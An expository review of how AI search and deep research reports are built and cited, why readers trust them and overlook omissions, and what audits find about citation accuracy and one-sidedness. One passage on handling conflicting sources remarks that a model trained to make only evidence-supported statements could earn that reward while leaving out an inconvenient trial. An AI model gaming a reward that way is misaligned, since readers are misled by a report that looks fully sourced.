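# Trust in AI-generated search reports: citations, perceived objectivity, omission and checking by users

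## What an AI search report is and what its reader has to judge

An AI search report is a text that a language model writes from web pages or other documents it has retrieved, usually with citations. A citation is a marker, often a number or a small link, that connects a statement to a source. Some reports are a single paragraph above ordinary search results, and others run to many pages. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* calls this practice generative search and contrasts it with traditional web search, which returns a ranked list of pages.

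A user given a ranked list of search results decides which pages to open, compares them and forms an answer. An AI search system does this work and gives the user a finished report. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of Google's AI answers to health questions, describes this as a shift in who selects and evaluates sources, from the user to Google's Gemini model. The user still has to judge whether the report's statements are true, whether it treats the question fairly, and whether it leaves out anything that would change the answer. Citations let the user check the statements in the report but are much less useful for finding what it omits.

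### Short summaries and long reports

Google's AI Overviews are the most widely seen short form. An overview is a brief prose answer with links, placed above the other search results. According to *Does the Citation Matter?*, overviews reach 2.5 billion users a month. Google's systems choose which queries get one, without the user asking, and the company has not published the criteria. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) note in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that many people may not realise a machine wrote what they are reading. AI Mode, which Google introduced as an opt-in experiment in March 2025, handles more complex questions and accepts follow-ups.

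Most products that write long research reports are called "deep research". Google released one in Gemini in December 2024, OpenAI and Perplexity in February 2025, and Anthropic in April 2025, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Research* (Xu and Peng, 2025). OpenAI wrote in *Introducing deep research* (2025) that its product takes 5 to 30 minutes to produce a report, draws on hundreds of online sources, and can cite particular sentences or passages in them. Since February 2026, users of OpenAI's product have been able to restrict its searches to sites they trust and interrupt a run with new instructions.

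*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, separates the two forms by how much the system has to combine. In what the survey calls agentic search, the system looks for an answer in a small set of sources and returns it briefly, with citations. In integrated research, it combines many kinds of evidence, some of it conflicting, in a structured report. Opening every link under a short summary may take a few minutes, but checking a report with a hundred sources would take more than eight hours at five minutes a source. Readers may also judge gaps differently, since they expect a paragraph to leave things out, while a long report with many headings can give the impression of an exhaustive search.

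### How a cited report is made

Both forms go through much the same stages. The system turns the question into searches, retrieves pages and keeps some of them. A model then writes the text, and the system adds citations during the writing or afterwards. Errors can occur at any stage. Suppose, for example, that a reader asks whether a certain supplement lowers blood pressure.

Before searching, a model can break the user's question into several related searches, which Google's guide for website owners calls "query fan-out". In the guide's example, a question about a weedy lawn might lead to searches for the best herbicides, removal without chemicals and prevention. Some systems write all their searches at once. Others read the results of each search before writing the next, which takes longer but lets them follow up on what they find. Shi and colleagues warn that errors can also build up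 over many rounds. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead model plans the work and gives parts of it to "subagents", other models that search in parallel, according to a blog post by Willison (2025) that quotes the company at length.

The wording of the searches limits which pages they can find. For the supplement, searching for "benefits for blood pressure" will favour different pages than searching for "trial no effect". Google acknowledges in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that AI Mode may respond differently to a user who asks why an iguana is a good pet than to one who asks why it isn't.

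The search engine can return only pages in its index, its stored record of the web. To be eligible for Google's AI features, a page must be in Google's index, Google must be able to show a snippet of it, and the site must take part in these features through Search Console, Google's tool for site owners. A report of even a large trial cannot be a source for the answer if it is on a site that fails one of these conditions. Retrieval can also skew an answer when no particular page is missing. Google warns that AI Mode's responses may reflect the imbalance if the vast majority of the material on the web takes one view. Such an imbalance could arise for a supplement, because companies that sell it have more reason to publish pages about it than researchers who found that it does nothing.

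Retrieval often brings in more text than the model can use well, so the system filters it. One common method turns the question and each page into vectors, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and keeps the pages whose vectors are closest to the question's. The score is usually the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the page's vector d, q·d / (|q| |d|), which approaches 1 when the two texts have the same subject. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) objects that such a score captures shared topic but not the logical relation between evidence and conclusion. The score also doesn't measure the quality of a study, so a trial of forty people can score the same as a trial of a thousand.

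A high search ranking does not guarantee quality. Anthropic's testers noticed that early versions of its agents chose content farms, which mass-produce pages to attract search traffic, over authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs. According to the company's account, which Willison quotes, adding guidance on source quality to the agents' instructions helped. In systems with several agents, each agent also condenses what it has read before passing it on. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, in which both the content and the citations can get corrupted. A finding about adults who already had high blood pressure can turn into one about adults in general.

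The selected passages then go into the model's input, and the model is supposed to base its text on them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Google argues that it makes invented statements less likely, but acknowledges that AI Mode may misread a page, miss context or, in rare cases, state something false with confidence. When OpenAI launched its product in 2025, it listed further weaknesses, including that the product had trouble telling authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey uncertainty.

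At this stage the model also has to deal with sources that disagree. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) classifies failures here as "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias". Shi and colleagues describe several countermeasures. A system can give more weight to credible sources or set several agents to debate the evidence, or its developers can reward the model in training for statements that the supplied evidence supports. However, a model could earn that reward with a text that leaves out one of four trials, because the reward depends only on the evidence supplied. The search may also have found a trial that is missing from the report. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) places several kinds of failure after a successful retrieval, when the agent uses, integrates and presents what it has found.

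*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that produce each sentence and its citation marker together from systems that add or check the markers in a second pass over a finished draft. Anthropic's Research feature has a specialised subagent for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. When a system looks for sources after writing, it searches for a page that supports an existing sentence, so the search isn't aimed at finding pages that disagree.

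A citation may point to a source that does not exist, or to a real source that does not support the sentence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats these as separate problems. Readers can often detect an invented address by clicking on it, but when the link opens a real page on the right subject, they have to read the page and compare it with the sentence. *From Fluent to Verifiable* describes how ChemCrow, an AI system for chemistry, planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

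How much work it takes to compare a claim with its source depends on where the citation leads. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) sorts citations by the size of the evidence they point to, from a whole document down to a paragraph, a sentence or a few words. It also sorts them by style, such as an in-line marker, a separate list of references, a quotation or matching colours in the text and the source. Anthropic's developer documentation describes splitting documents into sentences so that its Claude models can cite a single one. Google announced changes to its links in May 2026 in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026). It now puts links directly beside the text they belong to, and desktop users who hover over a link see the name of the site or the title of the page, as 9to5Google reported in *Google making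 links in AI Mode and AI Overviews*. A highlighted snapshot goes further by showing a stored image of the source page or screen with the supporting passage marked. A source check is any act of looking at a cited source, from hovering over the link to reading the whole page.

### An accurate report that misleads

Now suppose that four trials of the supplement exist (all the figures are invented). Three are small, with 40, 50 and 60 participants. They found that the supplement lowered systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by an average of 6, 5 and 4 millimetres of mercury compared with a placebo. The fourth trial had 1,200 participants and found no difference between the supplement and a placebo. The report says that the supplement appears to lower blood pressure. It describes the three small trials correctly, with a working link to each, but does not mention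 the fourth.

A reader who opens all three links will find that every page exists and supports its sentence. The report would get full marks for citation recall and citation precision, which measure how well citations support statements, and would lose marks only for coverage, the share of the needed facts that it contains. Yet its answer badly overstates the effect. If each trial is weighted by its number of participants, the three small trials show an average fall of about 4.9 millimetres. Including the fourth trial, which the report omits, reduces the average to about 0.5. Researchers who combine trials use more refined weights, but these also generally give large trials more influence than small ones.

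An omission is relevant material missing from a report, whether the system never found it or found it and left it out. The reader cannot tell from the text whether the searches favoured positive results, the page was ineligible to appear in search results, a filter removed it, or the model left out contradictory evidence.

That definition includes the word "relevant" because any summary leaves out most of what its sources contain. Leaving out a fifth trial with thirty participants and a similar small benefit would hardly matter. Adding an opposing source does not always improve a report. Google says it designed AI Mode to be objective and comprehensive, and warns that it may therefore occasionally treat two things as equivalent when they are not. Some authors also use "omission" differently. Xu and colleagues use it for claims in AI Overviews that the cited page does not address, which is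 a fault in the citation.

Google's help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises users to click the supporting links, try other search results and ask the question in several ways. For the supplement, clicking the links would only confirm the three trials. Other results or a reworded question might turn up the fourth, but readers will only try these if they suspect a gap or habitually look for one.

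### Trust, reliance and perceived objectivity

Trust is a user's belief that they can depend on the report. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate how trustworthy they find a text, for instance from 1 to 7. Reliance is acting on the report or adopting its answer. Researchers measure it by behaviour, such as whether participants change an answer after reading.

A reader's rating of a report doesn't always match what they do with it. One reader might give the supplement report a 6 but buy nothing because their doctor has already prescribed something else. Another might give it a 3 and still order a bottle because it is cheap and looking further would take an evening. Reliance depends on the stakes, the time available and the alternatives as well as on belief, so a change in ratings does not by itself show that people will act differently.

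Perceived objectivity is the user's impression that a report is neutral, whether or not it is. Google says it designed AI Mode to present information as neutrally as possible and to avoid taking positions on disputed topics. A report can be worded neutrally and still favor one side through its selection of sources. The supplement report leans one way because it omits a trial. A reader who has never heard of that trial could reasonably find the report neutral, since it contains only participant numbers, measurements and links, with no enthusiastic adjectives.

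Calibrated reliance means relying on a report when it is right and not when it is wrong. Adopting the answer of a wrong report is overreliance. Calibration has to be judged over a range of reports, both right and wrong, because someone who accepts everything will look sensible if every report is correct. Suppose one person adopts the answers of 90 per cent of correct reports and 90 per cent of wrong ones, while another adopts 80 per cent and 20 per cent. The second person's reliance is far better calibrated, even though they rely on reports less overall.

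No sentence about the three trials in the supplement report is false, so the report is wrong only in the answer that readers take from it. An experimenter who scored it sentence by sentence would class it as correct, and would count the reader who orders the supplement as well calibrated.

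## Theories of why people trust, check and overlook gaps

The idea of calibration is older than AI search. Researchers developed it to study autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls, where people depend on machines they cannot fully understand. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews this work. It describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. It also describes operators in some paper mills who made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

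### Matching trust to what a system can do

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude towards a system in situations where the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. The person's beliefs about the system shape this attitude, which in turn shapes what they intend to do. They then act on that intention if time and effort allow.

Calibration, resolution and specificity describe how trust relates to a system's real capability. Calibration is how closely the two match. Trust that exceeds capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. For example, if a system answers 95 per cent of sports questions correctly but only half of legal ones, a user who rates their trust in both kinds of answer at about 5 out of 7 shows poor resolution. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment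 rather than to the whole system.

Specificity matters for cited reports because reporting what a page says and finding all the pages that matter are different abilities. A reader with a single level of trust for the whole system will carry confidence from one ability to the other. The theory predicts that after opening the three working links in the supplement report, such a reader will also trust its overall answer more, even though that answer is wrong.

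Lee and See also name three grounds for trust, which are performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A citation shows the reader a little of the process by indicating where a statement supposedly came from. Performance is harder to observe. A pilot can see an aircraft leave its course, but someone who takes a useless supplement because of a search report may never find out that the report misled them, in which case nothing corrects their trust.

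### Trust as giving up monitoring

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), a work of moral philosophy, describes trust as letting someone else look after a thing one cares about, with some discretion over how they do it. We expect a postman to deliver letters without tampering with them, but also to use some judgement when an address has changed. This discretion makes trust useful, but it also exposes the truster to harm they have not yet noticed. The argument applies well to omissions, because someone who asks for a report hands over the choice of sources and cannot tell from the report alone if that choice was bad.

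Baier distinguishes trust, which depends on another's good will, from mere reliance. Kant's neighbours told the time by his regular habits. If he had overslept, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were relying only on his habits. If a language model has no good will towards anyone, its users can rely on it but not trust it in Baier's sense. They might still trust the company behind it, since Baier allows firms to be trusted parties.

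Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, set this difficulty aside and take from Baier a measurable idea they call trust as "anti-monitoring". A customer who trusts a mechanic lets the mechanic work unsupervised, so less supervision indicates more trust. They applied this idea to citations and tested two predictions in an experiment. People who check citations should report less trust than people who don't, but the chance to check should raise trust, even among readers who never use it.

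A correlation between checking and low trust would not show which came first. Readers may open a source because they already doubt the report, or they may start to doubt it after finding that the source is poor. People also open links because they are curious or need a quotation. Trusting people can also be attentive. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures under one condition, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent.

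### Borrowed endorsement and impartial machines

Social proof, a principle associated with the psychologist Robert Cialdini, is the idea that people are more likely to do something when they see others doing it. Ding and colleagues extend it to citations, which they treat as a signal that an outside source endorses the answer. On this view, seeing a citation is enough to increase a reader's trust, even if the reader never opens it and perhaps even if it is irrelevant. They also expected five citations to produce more trust than one.

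Social proof applies only loosely to citations. A full restaurant shows that other people chose to eat there, but a numbered link does not show that anyone has accepted the report, and the cited page's author has probably never seen it. The reader's trust is closer to deference to the source's authority. Both explanations predict that citations can increase trust even when unread, but if authority is the reason, the name of the source should matter more than the number of links.

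The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar uses the term "machine heuristic" for the rule of thumb that machines are more objective and accurate than people. Ding and colleagues similarly suggest that users who want impartial information may trust AI systems more because these systems largely lack social motives. The heuristic predicts that readers will find a text more neutral if they believe a machine wrote it, regardless of its citations. This makes some sense because a model doesn't earn commission on, for example, supplements, but the pages it draws on may be written by people who do.

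Studies summarised by Lee and See complicate the prediction, because people in them responded to computers much as they respond to other people. Dominant users tended to prefer software that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tended to prefer more tentative wording. If readers respond to chatbots in the same way, a chatbot's tone may matter more to them than the fact that it is a machine.

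### When checking is worth the time

These accounts give little attention to effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) draw on behavioural economics to propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with an AI's explanation against the benefit. In their experiments, when explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and overrelied on the AI more. Overreliance fell when good work earned a larger bonus. When the task was harder, explanations reduced overreliance compared with showing the AI's prediction alone, because people had more reason to use them. They conclude that overreliance is at least partly "a strategic choice".

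A simple model, with invented numbers, applies the same reasoning to cited reports. A reader checks when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the reader's estimate of the chance that the report has a certain fault, d is the chance that a check will reveal the fault, L is the loss if the fault goes unnoticed, and c is the time the check takes. In this example, L is 60 minutes, the time the reader would waste by acting on a bad answer.

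The first case is a false statement. If the reader thinks a sentence has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, opening the link would expose the error 80 per cent of the time, and catching it would save 60 minutes, then checking saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes. The check takes 2 minutes, so it is worth doing.

Suppose the reader puts the chance of an omission at 30 per cent, three times as high as before. Clicking a citation will rarely reveal an omission, so d is only 0.05, and the expected saving is 0.3 × 0.05 × 60 = 0.9 minutes, less than the 2 minutes the click takes. An independent search is far better at finding gaps, but even with d at 0.6 its expected saving is 10.8 minutes and it takes 15. The reader sensibly does neither, so the omission goes unchecked even though it is the more likely fault. The search would become worthwhile if the loss exceeded about 83 minutes.

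Citations could lead people to check less even though they make checking easier, because they can affect both sides of the inequality. They lower c by putting the source one click away, but if they also reassure the reader, as social proof predicts, they lower p too. If seeing a link cut p for a false statement from 0.1 to 0.04, the expected saving would fall to 1.92 minutes, which is less than the 2 minutes needed to check.

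The model also shows how much a check that finds nothing wrong should reassure a reader. If a sentence had a 10 per cent chance of being false, and the check would have caught the error 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing wrong reduces the chance to about 2 per cent. Clicking a citation and finding nothing wrong should reduce the reader's estimate of the chance of the omission only from 30 per cent to about 29. A reader who wrongly believes that clicking catches half of all omissions will reduce it to about 18 per cent and be too confident that the report left nothing out.

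Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) similarly argue that, for AI advice in general, an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. They add that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation. A reader of a cited report can easily verify that a trial had 40 participants, but not that the report covers the trials that matter.

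### Why missing material goes unnoticed

Often it may not occur to readers that a report has left something out, which puts p, their estimate of the chance of an omission, near zero.

The classic experiment, reported in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), used a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. Engineers draw such diagrams to list the ways a system can fail. The full version had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some college students saw the full tree, and others saw one of two pruned versions with three of the six main branches missing. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused. The instructions warned everyone that the main categories probably did not cover all possibilities.

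A student who noticed that branches were missing should have moved their share into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the results and those of a repeat with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Participants and missing branches | "Other" with full tree | "Other" with pruned tree | "Other" if fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
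| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students who saw the first pruned tree moved only about a sixth of the missing share into "other". They gave most of the rest to the branches they could see, so the battery's share rose from 26.4 to 43.2 per cent. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, but by their own figures the mechanics did a little better, moving about two-fifths of the missing share. The groups of mechanics were very small, with 13 on the full tree and 16 on the pruned one, compared with 93 students on the full tree and 29 and 26 on the pruned versions. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later found similarly that people who knew more about the subject were less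 biased but still adjusted too little.

Part of the effect could come from the form of the question, since someone with 100 points to divide among four lines may simply spread them around. In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures from all causes to be less likely. That judgement didn't involve dividing points, so the form of the question is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Availability means that unmentioned causes are harder to think of. Credibility would be especially relevant to cited reports if readers assume that a careful-looking author has listed everything important.

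Consumer researchers call insensitivity to missing information "omission neglect". In the first experiment in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003), 171 students read comments about four features of a bicycle. One group read about cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and the other read about components, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds the researchers took the text away and asked which features matter most in judging any bicycle. Students listed an average of 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four that only the other group had seen. Because each group read about only one set, the gap between these averages cannot come from one set being more important.

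The students may partly have written down whatever was fresh in their memory. Even so, if readers judge a report's completeness by the points it happens to mention, it will look complete to them. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues also describe an earlier camera study in which people with low or moderate knowledge were as favourable and as confident after reading a few good points as after reading many. They became more moderate only when something made them aware that important information was missing.

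People can overlook missing arguments, just as they can overlook missing product features. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) studied 1,261 Americans who read about a fictional school with too little water, according to ScienceBlog. Some read only reasons to merge it with another school, some only reasons against, and some both. Those who read one side believed their information was about as adequate as those who read both did. The side they read strongly influenced their decision, and they expected most other people to decide the same way.

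Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026) argue in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* that even people who notice missing information often fill it in by inference and then feel more certain. A reader who notices that the supplement report contains nothing about large trials might conclude that nobody has run one.

Some conditions make people more alert to missing information. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that people overweighted the given features less when they thought about their criteria before reading, or when they also saw a product described by different features. This suggests that readers of search reports could benefit from listing what a good answer would need before reading one, or from comparing two reports. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people detect omissions more readily when judging the near future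 than the distant future, so someone about to order the supplement may be more alert than someone who might try it next year.

### Where the theories disagree

Replacing a report's citations with links to unrelated pages would test whether the appearance of support is enough to raise trust. Social proof predicts that the links will raise trust as long as nobody opens them, while readers with calibrated trust would gain no confidence from them. Varying the number of links would also test whether endorsements add up, in which case five links should raise trust more than one.

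If checking is mainly a sign of distrust, as the anti-monitoring theory holds, people who check more should trust less. Under the cost model, readers can check more with no change in trust, because the stakes have risen or the source has become easier to inspect. An experimenter could test this by keeping the text fixed and making the supporting passage quicker to find. If people then checked more but trusted the text as much as before, the result would favour the cost model. Asking people to rate their trust before and after they open a source would help to show whether doubt causes checking or results from it.

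Telling readers that a person has reviewed the report should raise trust through social proof, because the review is an endorsement, but under the machine heuristic it could also make the report seem less objective, because the reviewer might have an agenda. Researchers would therefore need to measure trust and perceived objectivity separately.

Higher stakes alone may not make readers check for omissions. Suppose the loss from a missed gap doubles to 120 minutes. A reader who already puts the chance of a gap at 30 per cent (p = 0.3) now expects an independent search to save 21.6 minutes, more than the 15 it takes. A reader who has barely considered the possibility (p = 0.02) expects to save less than 1.5 minutes and still won't search. If omission neglect is the main obstacle, a larger reward for a correct answer will therefore do little by itself, while a prompt that names the kind of evidence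 that might be missing should lead many more readers to look for it.

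## Audits of how accurate and complete the reports are

To judge whether people trust AI search reports too much or too little, researchers need to know how accurate and complete the reports are. They find out through audits, in which they ask one or more systems a set of questions, save the answers and score them. Most audits score citations, because anyone can open a cited page and check whether it contains the statement. Completeness is harder to score because someone first has to decide what a complete answer would contain.

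### Three fractions

citation recall = statements that their citations fully support / all statements about the world

citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

coverage = needed facts that the report contains / all needed facts

Suppose a report has ten sentences, and its citations fully support eight of them. Its citation recall is 8/10 = 0.80. If nine of its twelve citations support the sentence they belong to, its citation precision is 9/12 = 0.75. If it contains six of the fifteen facts a good answer needs, its coverage is 6/15 = 0.40.

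As in the supplement example, the citation scores don't measure coverage. A report with all fifteen facts could score 0.80 for recall and 0.75 for precision, and so could a report with none. Improving the citation scores can even lower coverage. Suppose the system deletes the two unsupported sentences, and all three bad citations are in them. Recall and precision both rise to 1.00, but if those sentences contained one of the six needed facts in the report, coverage falls to 5/15, or 0.33.

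### How often citations support the text

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) defined recall and precision this way in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an audit that later audits still cite. Under their rule for partial support, several citations can jointly support a sentence. For example, a sentence might claim that cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol. If one cited page supports the first claim and another supports the second, both citations count as supporting the sentence.

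"Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines" tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023, with 1,450 queries each. The queries ranged from old Google searches to new Reddit questions and essay titles from an Oxford entrance exam. Paid annotators compared the answers with the cited pages. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of sentences (recall), and 74.5 per cent of citations supported their sentence (precision). Recall ranged from 11.1 per cent for YouChat to 68.7 per cent for Perplexity. Bing Chat had the highest precision, at 89.5 per cent.

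The annotators rated each answer's usefulness before judging its citations, and gave an average of 4.50 out of 5. Systems whose answers were rated more useful tended to have less precise citations (r = −0.96), although this correlation is based on only four systems' averages. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying from sources explains this. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, for example, Bing Chat copied sentences about biological evolution that its sources supported but that did not answer the question. They also caution that verifiable sentences are not necessarily true, since a cited page can be wrong, and that true sentences can lack a citation.

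A much larger audit covers Google's AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split these into 98,020 claims and compared each one with the full text of the overview's cited pages. It found 11.0 per cent of the claims unsupported: 7.0 per cent appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7 per cent were contradicted by a cited page, and 1.4 per cent concerned points on which the cited pages disagreed. For instance, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while its source said that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

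Some of these faults may be measurement errors. The researchers could not collect text from social media and video sites, so a claim from a YouTube video would count as unsupported. If those sites supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Weather forecasts also changed before the researchers saved the pages. But the model missed about a sixth of the facts when it split sample overviews into claims, and nobody knows how well the citations supported those facts. The verdicts seem sound, since human annotators agreed with 98 of the 100 they checked.

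The support rates of 51.5 per cent in 2023 and 89 per cent in the newer audit cannot be read as a trend, because the audits measured support differently. Liu and colleagues required a sentence's own citations to support all of it, whereas Xu and colleagues accepted support for a claim from any page that the overview cited. A link attached to the wrong sentence would therefore count against a system only in the older audit. The questions also differed, and more than half of the trending queries were about sport. Health answers had the best support, at 94.8 per cent of claims, but only 74 of the overviews were about health.

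The share of claims with support also differs from the share of overviews that were fully supported, which was only 41.9 per cent. In 2.7 per cent of overviews, fewer than half of the claims had support.

### Long research reports

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited nine search and research products with eight measures they developed from an earlier interview study. They asked 303 questions, 168 on debated topics and 135 from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology. For each answer, they built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other which sources actually supported it. Comparing the grids shows how many citations are accurate and how many statements no listed source supports.

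The table gives their results for five research agents as of 27 August 2025. It shows unsupported statements as a share of the statements relevant to the question. One-sidedness applies only to the debate questions.

| Research agent | Unsupported statements | Accurate citations | One-sided answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
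| Perplexity deep research | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Gemini deep research | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |

GPT-5's reports seem to have a similar rate of unsupported statements to AI Overviews, but they are far longer. They averaged about 142 statements, about 124 of them relevant, so a typical report would contain about 15 unsupported statements. An overview, with about 13 claims, would contain one or two.

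The figures for the weaker products may be unreliable. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and six citations, of which three or four were accurate. Yet if 97.5 per cent of its relevant statements had no support, a typical report would contain less than one supported relevant statement. These figures are consistent only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements the judge classed as irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3 per cent in its table and 40.3 per cent in its text.

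GPT-5 made about 80,000 judgments of whether a source supported a statement. On a sample of 100, its judgments correlated only moderately with those of human annotators (0.62). One of the products it judged was also built on GPT-5, and that product scored best. The large gap between that product and the others may well be real, but the exact percentages are less certain.

Newer work suggests that the typical fault is now a real source that does not support the statement it is cited for. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations by AI agents working on biomedical questions. Only about 0.7 per cent had an invented identifier, but 15.9 per cent of the real ones did not support the statement. One model, GLM-5.1, invented far more identifiers than the others. About 15 per cent of its identifiers did not exist, and many of these were clinical trial registration numbers it had produced from memory.

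Hirsch and colleagues traced such errors to particular agents within research systems. Agents that summarised a single document made few mistakes, but most of the others made many. In systems with stronger models, the main fault of the lower-level agents was invented content, and the main fault of the orchestrator, which directs the others, was wrong citations. Changes aimed at these faults have so far improved citations modestly without a new model, raising citation recall by 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7.

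### Tests on news

In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested how well eight AI search tools could identify news articles. It gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review, reports that the tools answered more than 60 per cent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37 per cent and Grok 3 on 94 per cent. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 answers. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages.

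The researchers had chosen excerpts that an ordinary Google search would trace to the original within the first three results, so the tools failed at a task that Google does well. However, few people use AI search to find the source of a passage, and the researchers ran each query only once. The result shows how badly a tool can do at this task, but it doesn't measure how often everyday answers are wrong.

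The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a test closer to everyday use. For their report *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent.

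Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72 per cent of its answers, while none of the other assistants exceeded 24 per cent. Without Gemini, the overall share of answers with a significant problem of any kind would have been about a third. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51 per cent in its earlier study to 37 per cent.

The journalists worked for organisations with a stake in how AI companies use news. The prompts also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Few users would ask for this, and it gave the assistants an extra way to fail. However, the journalists knew the stories and could spot errors that a comparison with the cited page would miss. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the figures in July 2026, although AI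 companies had released new models since the test.

### Missing context, sides and sources

The EBU and BBC study includes real answers that mislead by omission, as the invented supplement report does. One ChatGPT answer stated that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, which would be 11 per cent. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86 per cent. Another answer, from Copilot, drew on an article about a radio debate but reported only one of the two opposing views.

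Copilot had significant problems with context in 23 per cent of its answers, compared with about 10 per cent for each of the other chatbots. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot's answers were the shortest. If so, the score partly reflects a choice about length, which some readers would welcome. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports similar results from other audits, in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement.

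*DeepTRACE* used a simpler test of balance for its debate questions. It counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against. A report with forty statements on one side and one on the other would pass. Even so, every research agent in the table gave one-sided answers to more than half of the questions.

However, many of the questions were leading. One asked why alternative energy cannot effectively replace fossil fuels. A list of reasons answers that question as worded and might suit a student preparing one side of a debate, but a reader trying to find out whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels also needs the other side. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that GPT-5 gave one-sided answers to both the positive and the negative version of the same question, so the user's wording could determine which side they read.

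Another approach is to look at which sources a system chooses and how much it uses each one. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search queries to several systems, including Google's AI Overviews, ordinary Google Search and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search. Of the 100 websites that each system cited most often, Google's overviews and its ordinary results shared 68, but GPT-4o-mini shared only about a quarter with either. GPT-4o-mini took 27 per cent of its citations from encyclopedias and reference sites and almost none from social media. People who ask different systems the same question can therefore get answers based on largely different websites.

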